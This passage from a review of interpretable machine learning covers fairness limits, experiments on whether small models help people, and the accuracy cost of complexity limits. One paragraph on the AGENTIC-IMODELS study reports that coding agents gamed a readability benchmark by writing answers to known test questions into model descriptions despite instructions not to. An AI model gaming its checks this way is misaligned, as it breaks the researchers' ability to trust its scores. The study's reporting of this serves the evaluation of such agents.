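Here $h^*$ is the most accurate model and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance in percentage points. The gap measures unfairness, such as the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts a default. Minimising and then maximising the gap gives its full range among good models of size at most $k$. The solver can prove that no model in the class does better, and if it finds a fairer model, a lender cannot claim that none was available. The method avoids both the long list and the penalty per leaf, because it limits size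 directly.

The researchers applied this to point-based scores and to decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin. Strict size limits narrowed the range of fairness that good models could achieve, and sometimes harmed some groups more than others. Someone who fixes the size first may therefore unknowingly rule out the fairest models.

One of their example scores, from a set with a loose tolerance of 20 percent, predicts whether a credit card customer will default. It gives five points for each of two recent late payments, two for each of several other facts and two for being female, and it predicts a default if the total is above ten. A man with both late payments and none of the other facts gets ten points and is not predicted to default, while a woman with the same record gets twelve and is. Anyone who reads the score can see this, and the builder can then forbid points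 for sex and run the search again.

The proof covers only the training data. The example score was right for 84 percent of the training cases but only 80 percent of the test cases, and the gap between groups can also differ between the two sets. A lender using this method to show its model is fair should therefore measure the gap again on new applicants.

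## Does a smaller model help people understand it and decide better?

The limits in the previous sections apply to things a computer can count, such as features or leaves. Whether a lower count helps people depends on what they do with the model. A nurse may need to work out by hand what it will predict for a given case (*simulate* it). A loan officer may need to notice when a prediction is badly wrong. An organisation usually wants its staff to make better decisions with the model than without it. Experiments show clearly that people can simulate small models more easily, but there is much less evidence that small models help them notice mistakes or make better decisions.

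### The apartment experiments

In the largest test, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood.

All participants saw the same eight features of each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two of these features or all eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or a black box. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

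This model worked well on ordinary apartments but overvalued extra bathrooms. A 750-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms sold for $649,000, but the model's formula gives $1.19 million. The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the formula gives about $1.5 million. Someone who noticed the mistake would estimate a much lower price than the formula gives.

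In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the US median. The table shows the main test statistics converted into standard deviations. On this scale, researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
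|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in simulating the model | Two visible features against the other three versions | 0.88 lower | 0.98 lower | Not measured | Not measured |
| Distance from the model's price, ordinary apartments | Two visible features against eight hidden ones | No significant difference (0.06) | No significant difference (0.06) | No significant difference (0.09) | Not measured |
| Distance from the model's price, three-bathroom apartment | Visible models against hidden ones | 0.19 smaller | 0.34 smaller | No significant difference (0.01) | 0.37 smaller without a warning |

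People who saw two coefficients were much better at simulating the model. People who saw eight did worst, worse even than people who saw none. They also strayed furthest from the model's prices on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers had not planned this last analysis, but the pattern appeared in both experiments. It is the best evidence here for keeping a model small if people will see its contents.

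Being able to simulate the model did not make people more willing to follow it. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model estimated prices more accurately than those without one, but they would have done better still by accepting the model's prices unchanged. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the small visible model than in the large hidden one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely.

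The third experiment measured this in another way. Participants priced every apartment before they heard about any model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers calculated the *weight of advice*:

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction. Someone who moves from 800,000 to 900,000 dollars after seeing a prediction of one million has a weight of 0.5. The small visible model and the large hidden one had no significantly different effect on this weight.

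#### Why visible models hid mistakes

People who could see the coefficients were worse at correcting the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment, though the difference was small to moderate. For the less unusual two-bathroom apartment, seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price. The number of features had no consistent effect on error-spotting. For the three-bathroom apartment, its effect was not significant in the first experiment and small in the next two.

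Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, in which people focused on the coefficients and overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Another possible cause is that participants who understood the formula had just written down a high guess of the price the model would predict, which may have raised their own estimates.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step. Visible coefficients still made people worse at correcting the price, so their own earlier guesses cannot be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved people's estimates further from the inflated price, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference between visible and hidden models was no longer significant when it was shown.

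This result fits the overload explanation but does not prove it. A red warning would help anyone who had missed the extra bathrooms, even if they missed them because they trusted a simple formula. Visible coefficients did no harm in the third experiment, where people had studied each apartment before seeing the model. A hospital could have doctors record their own judgement before seeing the model's prediction, or it could flag unusual patients automatically.

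The coefficients did help the researchers find mistakes, because they designed the odd apartments by using the formula to see how much another bathroom would add to the predicted price. An auditor with time to study a model can do the same, even if a loan officer with a queue of applicants doesn't have that time.

The participants were members of the public making low-stakes guesses with one linear model. Those with the two-feature version knew six facts that the model ignored, which may have made it seem crude. Doctors who know which facts matter might react differently.

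### Telling a better model from a worse one

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested whether people could tell which of two models was more accurate. Its 796 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, saw bar charts of the most important features in two models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Both were tested on New York prices, so the New York model was the right choice.

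The charts showed between 1 and 19 features. The number of features had an estimated effect of 0.02 on the log-odds of a right answer, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.06, so there was no evidence that the number of features affected accuracy.

However, participants could barely do the task. They chose correctly 54.8 percent of the time with charts of random feature importances, and between 50.9 and 61.6 percent of the time with real explanations, depending on the method. When people are close to guessing, showing them fewer features is unlikely to help or harm them much. The experiment also varied the number of features in the chart while the underlying models kept all of theirs, so it is weak evidence about how large a model should be when people read the model itself.

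### How tree size affects readers

For decision trees, the length of the path a reader has to follow matters more than the size of the whole tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave a 98-question survey to 69 people, 52 of whom finished it. Participants included data-mining experts, students and other IT specialists. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and fish, and had three to 11 leaves.

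When people used a decision tree to classify an animal, a longer path significantly increased the time they took in 13 of 18 comparisons and the difficulty they reported in 16. Extra leaves had a weaker effect, mostly on questions that already needed a long path. Neither affected accuracy, because people answered almost 98 percent of these questions correctly.

The number of leaves mattered more when people had to search the whole tree. In the hardest task, they looked for a property that was unusual for a class, such as flightlessness in birds, and only 73 percent of answers were right. Experts scored 89 percent and students 64 percent, so testing students may underestimate how well trained staff would do.

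People's average ratings of difficulty across 11 trees also correlated more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with the depth of the tree (0.57). People had no clear preference between two nine-leaf trees shown side by side, one with a depth of two and the other with a depth of four. But no tree had an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend". The survey therefore supports preferring four leaves to ten, but it doesn't identify a point at which a tree becomes too large to read.

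A model's format can also affect how well people understand it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested business students who had never used decision tables, trees or rules. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. Piltaver and colleagues report that the results favoured decision tables in which each case matches exactly one entry. Presenting the smallest acceptable tree as a table might therefore help inexperienced readers further.

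### Letting readers guide the search

Since no single count predicts what people find easy, a builder could measure ease directly. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, search for the model $M$ that maximises

$$p(X \mid M)\; p(M)$$

The first term is high when the model fits the data $X$ accurately. The second is a *prior*, which in Bayesian statistics expresses a preference among models before anyone considers how well they fit. A size penalty is usually equivalent to a prior that favours small models. Lage and colleagues instead base the prior on how quickly people can simulate the model:

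$$p(M) \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(t_{\max} - t(x_i, M)\big)$$

Here $t(x_i, M)$ is the average time people take to work out the prediction for case $x_i$, and $t_{\max}$ is a cap that excludes extreme times. Testing every model on people would be too expensive, so the method tests only a few:

1. The program trains hundreds of trees with randomly varied settings and rejects those below an accuracy threshold.
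2. People take a timed quiz of eight questions about one tree.
3. The program estimates the times for the untested trees, assuming that trees that rely on similar features take similar times. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. People then take a quiz on the tree with the lowest predicted time minus uncertainty, and the process repeats.

Suppose the program predicts 20 seconds for one tree, with an uncertainty of 2, and 22 seconds for another, with an uncertainty of 6. It subtracts the uncertainty from each prediction and tests the second tree, because 16 is lower than 18. That tree looks slightly slower but could turn out to be much faster.

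After ten rounds, the search had settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and a tree with the fewest features for predicting income from census data. The program chose these trees using only response times, without access to the node, path or feature counts.

Only nine machine-learning researchers tested the mushroom trees and seven tested the census trees, and the differences in time were not statistically significant. Times were noisy in an earlier pilot on Mechanical Turk, averaging 31.6 seconds for a tree with medium-length paths and 30.9 seconds for one with long paths, with overlapping margins of error. Lage and colleagues got steadier results by having the same people test every tree. Practice explained little of the improvement, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

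Computer simulations give firmer support for the basic idea. The researchers assumed that readers cared about one count, such as path length, and then selected models by a different count. Using the wrong count could rank the best model far down the list. Measuring the right count on a few cases often worked better than measuring the wrong one on a thousand.

*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes a related method for medical data. In its experiments, people learned to use trees to identify suspected cancer. The researchers then trained a model that used a tree's characteristics to predict how well people would understand it, and used this model to choose trees for a new task about Crohn's disease. Both understanding and classification improved. This is closer to evidence of better decisions than response times are, although a classification task partly measures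 how well people can apply the tree they are given.

Herman (2017) warns in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that optimising for people's reactions can favour persuasive explanations over ones that describe the model accurately. The danger is greatest for an explanation of a black box, which can become more convincing by becoming less accurate. A tree that makes the predictions itself cannot misdescribe them, but doctors who choose the tree they like best may choose one that repeats their own mistakes.

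### What a count leaves out

#### Meaning and correlation

Two trees of the same size can differ a lot in how easy they are to read. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare a tree whose features and classes had meaningful names with the same tree under meaningless names. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average preference for meaningful names was 1.54. The preference for a four-leaf tree over a ten-leaf tree was 1.92, so good names mattered nearly as much as removing six leaves. Lage and colleagues cite a medical case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones.

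Correlated features cause another problem. The eight-feature apartment model subtracted money for each additional room because it already included bedrooms and bathrooms as separate features. A reader could easily mistake this for an error. Removing the total number of rooms would shorten the formula by only one term, but might make it much easier to understand.

#### One person's decision

A refused loan applicant may never see the whole model and mostly needs to know what led to the refusal. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, measure this with the *sparse explanation value*:

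$$\text{SEV}(x) = \min_{S} |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_{S \to r}) = \text{approve}$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's data, $r$ is a typical approved applicant, and $x_{S \to r}$ is $x$ with the features in $S$ replaced by their values in $r$. The measure is the smallest number of replacements that would change the decision. In an example from the FICO credit data, one replacement would change a tree's decision: raising the share of accounts that were never delinquent from 90 to 100 percent.

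This value can be low even when the model is very large. Sun and colleagues prove that it is 1 for a tree whenever the applicant's path includes a question whose other answer leads straight to approval. A tree with 200 leaves could therefore have a value of 1 for everyone it refuses. When they searched all the near-optimal trees for each dataset, they found accurate ones with an average of 1.00. Other trees of similar accuracy also had low values, so the measure is little help in choosing between them.

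A short explanation can also be impossible to act on. Changing a 21-year-old's credit history from three years to 15 might reverse a refusal, but the applicant would have needed credit at age six. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing refused applicants with approved applicants who are more like them, but acknowledge that some changes remain invalid when one feature causes another. They did not test whether real applicants find the explanations useful.

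People who use a tree for one case at a time also care about its average path. Piltaver and colleagues propose measuring

$$\sum_{l} w_l\, d_l$$

where $d_l$ is the number of questions on the path to leaf $l$. If $w_l$ is the share of cases that reach the leaf, the total is the average number of questions per case. In a balanced tree with eight leaves, everyone faces three questions. Another eight-leaf tree might settle half of the remaining patients at each question. Its longest path would have seven questions, but the average would be about two. Falling trees use a similar idea to reach high-risk patients sooner.

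#### Complexity inside a question

A builder can also make a tree look smaller by making each question more complicated. In *Literati*, Upadhya and Cohen (2026) search for optimal *shape generalised trees*, in which a question can divide a feature's range at several points. For example, a single question could test whether a patient's temperature is below 36 or above 38 degrees, while an ordinary tree would need two questions.

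Their training objective charges for both kinds of complexity:

$$\min_{T} \; \text{errors}(T) + \sum_{v} \big(\lambda + \alpha K_v\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_v \leq K, \;\; \text{depth}(T) \leq D$$

where $K_v$ is the number of cut-offs in question $v$. With $K = 1$, this is an ordinary tree. With $K = 3$ and a depth of three, the tree still has at most seven questions and eight leaves, but it can contain 21 cut-offs instead of seven. A clinic that limited only the number of leaves would treat both trees as equally simple.

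Limiting the cut-offs separately at least makes this complexity visible. But the experiments measured only accuracy and running time, so they do not show whether people find one complicated question easier than two plain ones. Upadhya and Cohen cite the survey by Piltaver and colleagues to support their depth limit. That survey found that overall depth had little effect on how hard a tree seemed, but that long paths slowed people down, and a depth limit prevents long paths.

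### Choosing a limit

There is strong evidence that a linear model that staff must apply by hand is easier to simulate with two visible features than with eight. The apartment experiments did not test any number in between, so the common limit of five features is a convention. The limit of eight leaves for a tree is also a convention. Fewer leaves make a small tree look easier and help people who must search all of it, but the survey gives no basis for choosing eight over seven or nine.

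The evidence favours limiting the length of the path when staff look up one patient at a time, and the number of leaves when an auditor reads the whole tree. If the questions can have several cut-offs, the limit should cover those too.

There is no good evidence that limiting a model's size helps people catch mistakes. There is good evidence that warnings about unusual cases help, at least for apartment prices. It is also unclear whether smaller models lead to better decisions, because the large experiments used members of the public and the decision-tree studies mostly measured how well people could read or apply a tree. None of these studies observed doctors, lenders or judges making real decisions. A readability score from a language model cannot replace this missing evidence without a comparison against human readers.

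An organisation can run a small test before it sets a limit on model size. It could give the same few staff several accurate models of different sizes and time how long they take on real past cases, including some that the models got badly wrong. Comparing their decisions with those they make without any model would show whether the smaller models help them decide better, as well as being easier to read.

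## How much accuracy does a limit on complexity cost?

A size limit cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data, because every model within the limit is also available without it. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of all decision trees and $\mathcal{F}_k$ contains only those with at most $k$ leaves, then

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \text{training error}(f) \;\leq\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_k} \text{training error}(f)$$

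On new cases, however, the limited model can be better, equally good or worse. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how each outcome arises. They treat interpretability as a restriction on which models training may choose, so their results hold whether the restriction is a limit on the number of leaves or features, or a requirement that an expert approve the model.

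### Two sources of error

The researchers split a trained model's error on new cases into two parts:

$$\text{error on new cases} = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error}$$

The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the family could achieve across the whole population. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using a limited sample. A size limit can raise the approximation error but never lower it. It tends to lower the estimation error, because a smaller family has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

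Suppose the best tree of any size has an error of 18 percent and the best tree with at most eight leaves has an error of 20 percent. Suppose also that estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of training cases.

| Training cases | No limit | At most eight leaves | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18 + 9.0 = 27.0% | 20 + 3.0 = 23.0% | 4 points better |
| 5,000 | 18 + 2.8 = 20.8% | 20 + 0.9 = 20.9% | Almost none |
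| 500,000 | 18 + 0.3 = 18.3% | 20 + 0.1 = 20.1% | 1.8 points worse |

The two effects cancel at 4,500 cases, where the limit adds two points of approximation error and removes two points of estimation error. A clinic with few records might therefore get better predictions from a small tree, while a national insurer would lose some accuracy under the same limit.

The square root comes from a general bound on the estimation error. For $n$ cases and a family of capacity $C$, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where capacity measures how many different patterns of outcomes the family can fit. When the best model makes almost no mistakes, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so ten times as much data cuts it by 90 percent rather than 68 percent. A limit that rules out a nearly perfect model can prevent this faster improvement as well as raise the approximation error.

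These results apply only when someone decides which models count as interpretable without looking at the training data, as when a hospital fixes a limit of eight leaves in advance. They do not cover trial-and-error tuning, in which a builder trains a tree, looks at it and changes the settings until it seems readable.

A limit can also make a good model harder to find. For example, a rule might flag any patient who meets condition A, B or C, where each condition is a combination of yes-or-no facts. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast program can always learn an accurate rule of this form, even when a perfect one exists. A program can quickly learn an equivalent rule if it is allowed to write the rule as a long list of requirements, each with three alternatives. But with 20 facts there are up to 64,000 possible requirements, and the resulting list could be too long to read.

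### Why noisy data may favour simple models

In 2001 Leo Breiman, one of the statisticians behind CART, wrote that accurate prediction generally requires complex models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this is generally untrue for tables of data with noisy outcomes. Noise here means that two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Her argument draws on theory that she developed with Lesia Semenova and others:

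1. Noise makes a model's measured performance vary more from one sample to the next, so models that fit the training data well do worse on new cases.
2. The analyst responds by choosing from a simpler family of models.
3. In that family, a larger share of the models perform about equally well.
4. Simple functions can approximate more complicated ones, so a large set of good models probably includes some that are simpler still.

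A short calculation shows how noise narrows the differences between models. If a random share $\rho$ of yes-or-no outcomes is flipped, a model that would have had an error of $e$ has an expected error of

$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e$$

Suppose a complex model has an error of 5 percent and a simple one 10 percent when the outcomes contain no noise. If noise flips 30 percent of the outcomes, the errors become 32 and 34 percent, and the gap falls from five points to two. With 500 test cases, each measured error has a standard error of about two points, so the analyst might not be able to tell which model is better.

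The fourth step depends on how well simple models can approximate complex ones. If a patient's risk rises in a straight line from 10 to 30 percent with age, a tree with four leaves can stay within 2.5 percentage points of the true risk at every age. If the risk depends on whether the number of symptoms is odd or even, no small tree can approximate it well, however noisy the outcomes are.

The argument therefore holds only if there is enough noise to produce many good models and a simple family of models can approximate the complex one. Rudin expects it to fail for images and language, where the input usually determines the right answer. For example, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Very large neural networks have greatly improved predictions on such tasks.

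Even where both conditions hold, the theory does not guarantee a good model with five features or eight leaves. Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes additive models with a curve for each feature. She considers purely linear models too simple for many uses. In criminal justice, for example, the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off, which a single coefficient for age cannot represent.

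### The price of interpretability

A model builder can measure how much accuracy is lost to simplicity on a particular dataset by finding the best model at each level of complexity. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) gives a general way to do this, which treats a model as the result of a series of small steps, such as changing one coefficient or splitting one leaf of a decision tree. In the simplest version, a model's complexity is the smallest number of steps needed to build it. For a linear model that starts with no terms, this is the number of non-zero coefficients.

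Their worked example predicts a child's age from height and weight, two features with a correlation of 0.9. The table gives the lowest mean squared error for each number of terms.

| Terms | Best model | Squared error | Improvement from the last term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No features | 2.04 | |
| 1 | 1.27 × height | 0.42 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Compared with using two terms, using one raises the error by 0.17 and using none raises it by 1.79. If each term carries a penalty, the two-term model is best when the penalty is below 0.17, the one-term model when it is between 0.17 and 1.62, and the empty model when it is higher. Every model on the curve is therefore best at some penalty, unlike in the earlier tree example, where no penalty selected some of the models.

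The framework also allows a charge for the partial models that a reader meets along the way. Someone who reads the two-term formula from left to right first sees 2.12 × height, which has an error of 1.13 on its own. Someone who starts with the weight term sees −0.94 × weight, which has an error of 4.74. That is worse than using no features, because heavier children tend to be older. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore measure how hard a model is to read by

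$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k\, c(m_k)$$

where $c(m_k)$ is the error after step $k$, and the sum uses the best order of steps. A large $\gamma$ makes the number of steps matter most, while a small one makes an accurate first step matter most.

With $\gamma = 1$, the errors when starting with height add up to 1.13 + 0.25 = 1.38. A greedy method would start with 1.27 × height and then add the best weight term without changing the first coefficient. Its errors would be 0.42 and 0.39, for a total of 0.81. By this measure the greedy model is easier to follow, but its final error is 56 percent higher (0.39 instead of 0.25). The measure is an assumption about how people read, which these calculations do not test.

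### The gap on real data

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent comparison with opaque models. It compares single decision trees with XGBoost on 17 datasets, using five train-test splits. The table shows eight of the datasets.

| Dataset | Single tree | XGBoost | Extra errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aging | 80.3% | 80.0% | 3 fewer |
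| Bank | 90.5% | 90.9% | 4 |
| FICO credit | 70.5% | 71.2% | 6 |
| Income | 86.0% | 87.0% | 10 |
| Churn | 94.2% | 95.7% | 15 |
| Spam email | 92.5% | 95.3% | 27 |
| Wine | 83.4% | 88.6% | 52 |
| Rl | 76.1% | 82.8% | 66 |

Across all 17 datasets, the median gap was 1.5 percentage points and the average was 1.8. The gap was under one point on six datasets and over two points on another six. On the FICO credit data, it was smaller than the standard error of either result. This fits Rudin's argument about noise, but the gap can still be substantial on tabular data, as it was on wine and Rl.

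The researchers selected the trees' settings for accuracy, so a strict limit of eight leaves could cost more than the table suggests.

#### Which readable method to use

The choice of readable method can affect accuracy, as can the size limit. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. It included no opaque models, so its results do not measure the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models.

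For numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, came next, along with an additive neural network and a lasso that could use powers and products of features. Ordinary linear models and single trees ranked lower. EBMs did not perform statistically significantly better than symbolic regression, so a formula could often compete with an EBM's collection of curves. The ordinary lasso performed about as well as linear regression with every feature, using far fewer terms.

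For yes-or-no outcomes, which are more common in medical and credit decisions, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. Properties of the data, such as the number of cases and the balance of outcomes, rarely predicted which method would be best, so a lender has to train several kinds of model on its own data to find the best one.

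Symbolic regression gave an example of a preference for small models reducing accuracy more as data grew. It did exceptionally well on small datasets, but its ranking fell as the number of cases increased. More training time did not help, and the formulas stayed short. Billa and colleagues suggest that the rule for selecting a formula penalised complexity too heavily, which would match the theory of approximation error.

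GOSDT's optimal trees were much smaller than those from the standard greedy method and performed almost as well, but they also took about 100 times as long to train.

#### Models built by AI agents

Coding agents can now search for new kinds of readable model. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had versions of Claude and Codex repeatedly rewrite a program for predicting numerical outcomes. After each change, the agent received separate scores for accuracy and readability. Nine runs produced 467 working methods, which the researchers compared with 16 existing ones on 65 datasets.

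To measure readability, they gave a language model the printed description of a trained model and asked questions about its behaviour. For example, the description might be

$$y = 2.98\,x_0 + 1.97\,x_1 + 0.03\,x_2 + 0.01$$

and the question might ask for the prediction when $x_0 = 2$ and the other features are zero. The right answer is 5.97. Other questions asked which feature mattered most, or what input would produce a given prediction. The score is the share of questions that the language model answered correctly.

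To compare accuracy, the researchers ranked all the methods on each dataset, averaged each method's ranks and put the averages on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy rank | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| HingeEBM, built by an agent | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, built by an agent | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.60 to 0.82 | 0.69 |

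TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables. It ranked above the other existing methods, which is evidence against Rudin's claim that neural networks have not improved, and cannot improve, predictions on noisy tables. But the ranks don't show how much better it was, and not all of the 65 datasets were noisy. Each dataset had at most 1,000 cases, so the ranking may differ on larger ones.

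The agents saw only 43 of the 200 readability questions. Some of their methods scored well on those and much worse on the other 157. Singh and colleagues inspected these methods and found that, in many of them, the agents had written answers to the known questions directly into the printed description, despite being told not to. The scores in the table come from the 157 held-out questions, so memorised answers do not explain them.

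Some of the best new methods show the reader a simpler model than the one that makes the predictions. HingeEBM, for example, prints a simplified linear equation, so someone who checks a loan decision against it may get a different answer. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here. The researchers also say they do not know how well the readability score reflects what people understand.

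### Making small models more accurate

#### Choosing the training data

A small model may learn more from a selected sample than from all the data. In *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models*, Ghose and Ravindran (2019) developed a program that draws a sample, trains a model of the required size on it, and tests the model on separate data with the original mix of cases. The program uses the result to choose the next sample, for up to 3,000 rounds with decision trees. Eight numbers control the sampling, including the sample's size and how strongly it favours areas where the outcome changes.

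In an artificial example, this raised a depth-five tree's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 63.6 to 71.9 percent. The researchers suggest that the sample guides CART towards useful questions it might otherwise miss because it looks only one question ahead. Unlike a larger tree, a small one has no room to correct a poor early question with later ones.

The results on 13 real datasets support this explanation. The median relative improvement in F1 was 4.7 percent at a depth of three, 3.6 percent at five and 0.7 percent at ten. The very large gains were mostly on tasks with many possible outcomes. Of the six datasets with two outcomes, four improved by less than 1 percent at a depth of five and none by more than 4.6 percent. An improvement of 4.6 percent would raise an F1 score of 0.70 to about 0.73.

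The researchers did not count any result as worse than ordinary training, because the search could always return to the original data. They compared the method with greedy trees. An optimal search would fix some of the mistakes that the method corrects, so the benefit may be smaller for optimal trees. A selected sample also distorts the risk shown in each leaf, as the balanced mortality data did for falling trees.

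In *Data Selection*, Ghose (2022) later extended the idea to trees that describe groups found by a clustering program. With the original data, CART performed much worse than two specialised methods from 2020 and 2021, but with selected data it ranked between them. CART was already known to do badly on the five datasets, so there was more room for improvement than usual.

#### Removing the need for deep trees

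If each tree in an XGBoost model splits only once, the model is additive, and a reader can plot each feature's effect separately. Deeper trees allow features to interact, which makes separate plots impossible. Model builders often take the better performance of deeper trees as evidence that the data contain complicated interactions.

Panton, Leech and Aitchison (2023), in *Decision trees compensate for model misspecification*, show that five other faults can make deep trees look necessary:

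- **Too little training.** In simulated data with no interactions, the average error at a low learning rate was 1.09 with one question per tree and 0.85 with a depth of three. At a higher rate, the one-question trees did better, with errors of 0.79 and 0.84.
- **The wrong scale.** Suppose a small red gem costs $100, blue doubles the price and large size triples it. A large blue gem costs $600. Adding the separate effects of colour and size gives only $400, so an additive model needs an interaction. A model that multiplies the effects does not.
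- **Several outcomes added together.** Injuries at a zoo may include bites and scratches with different causes, although the records give only the total.
- **Several populations mixed together.** Honest and fraudulent insurance customers may follow different patterns, even if no record says who belongs to which group.
- **Missing features.** The model may combine the available features in complicated ways to make up for one that nobody recorded.

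To address the third fault, the researchers built a readable alternative that fits several simple formulas and adds their predictions. On simulated data with three hidden processes and four yes-or-no features, it needed 15 coefficients. Its average error was 2.02, the same as for 100 trees with a depth of three, while one-question trees had an error of 2.94. With eight features, it needed 27 coefficients and slightly outperformed the best trees.

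These tests all used simulated data in which the researchers knew the fault. They show that deep trees can be more accurate even without real interactions, but not how often this happens in hospital or credit records. A builder can easily check the amount of training and the scale before giving up on a readable model. A missing feature is harder to fix, and Panton and colleagues recommend looking for it, since recording one more fact can make the model simpler.

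#### Deferring hard cases

A tree may be accurate enough for most people but not for everyone. In the method that Heile, Seltzer and colleagues developed, each leaf either makes a prediction or passes the case to a second tree. That tree can pass the remaining hard cases to XGBoost. For each tree, the program tries to minimise

$$\tau\,(\text{leaves} - 1) + \sum_i \big(\text{error}_i + \eta\,\text{deferred}_i\big)$$

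where $\text{error}_i$ is 1 if the final prediction for case $i$ is wrong, $\text{deferred}_i$ is 1 if the tree passes the case on, and $\tau$ and $\eta$ are the charges for extra leaves and for deferral.

Suppose a leaf contains 100 patients. The best single prediction is wrong for 20 of them, and XGBoost is wrong for eight. Deferring to XGBoost has a penalty of $8 + 100\eta$, compared with 20 for making the prediction, so the leaf defers if $\eta$ is below 0.12. For example, it defers at $\eta = 0.05$, where the penalty for deferring is 13, and predicts at $\eta = 0.15$, where that penalty is 23.

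When the method could pass at most a quarter of test cases to XGBoost, its average gap to XGBoost was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for single trees. The gap fell from 5.2 points to 0.8 on the wine data but was still 3.1 on Rl. In a wider comparison, the method came within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets when it deferred about 40 percent of cases.

The builder must again choose a penalty, this time for deferring cases, but can also set the largest acceptable share of deferred cases. The researchers used the test cases, without their outcomes, to check whether each setting met that limit. Deferral rates were similar on the training and test cases, so a builder could probably use the training data for this check instead.

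The drawback for risk-sensitive uses is that people with the hardest cases get the opaque prediction. Heile and colleagues found that XGBoost's error on deferred cases could be more than ten times the tree's error on the cases it kept. A refused borrower in this group may be the least able to question the decision despite having the strongest reason to. Using an EBM or another small tree for the final step would keep every prediction readable but might reduce accuracy.

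### What a point of accuracy means

The median accuracy gap of 1.5 percentage points between single trees and XGBoost means 15 extra errors per thousand predictions. How serious a gap is depends partly on the error rate of the more accurate model. On a dataset of phishing websites, a gap of about two points meant 47 errors per thousand instead of 27, an increase of 77 percent. On California housing data, a similar gap meant 111 errors per thousand instead of 90, an increase of 23 percent.

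The type of error matters more than the total. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a readable model makes 15 more errors than an opaque one. If all 15 are missed cases, the readable model misses an extra 30 percent of the people who are ill. If all 15 are false alarms, an extra 1.6 percent of the healthy patients get an unnecessary test. In lending, a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant, while the lender loses money when it approves someone who does not repay.

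A size limit can also concentrate errors in a small group. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition that changes their treatment, leaving out the question that identifies them lowers a tree's accuracy by at most two percentage points. An algorithm with a tight limit on leaves may omit that question, even though the tree could then be wrong about all 20 patients. Langlade and colleagues also found that strict limits sometimes harmed some groups more than others. A hospital should therefore compare missed cases and false alarms for each important group before it decides that an accuracy gap is small.

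An opaque model, by contrast, may contain a mistake that nobody can see. Test accuracy does not reveal a mistake that is also in the test data. If hospital records list the wrong outcome for some patients, a model that repeats those errors scores as correct. Readable rules exposed a mistake of this kind in the hospital mortality study, where organ donors appeared twice.

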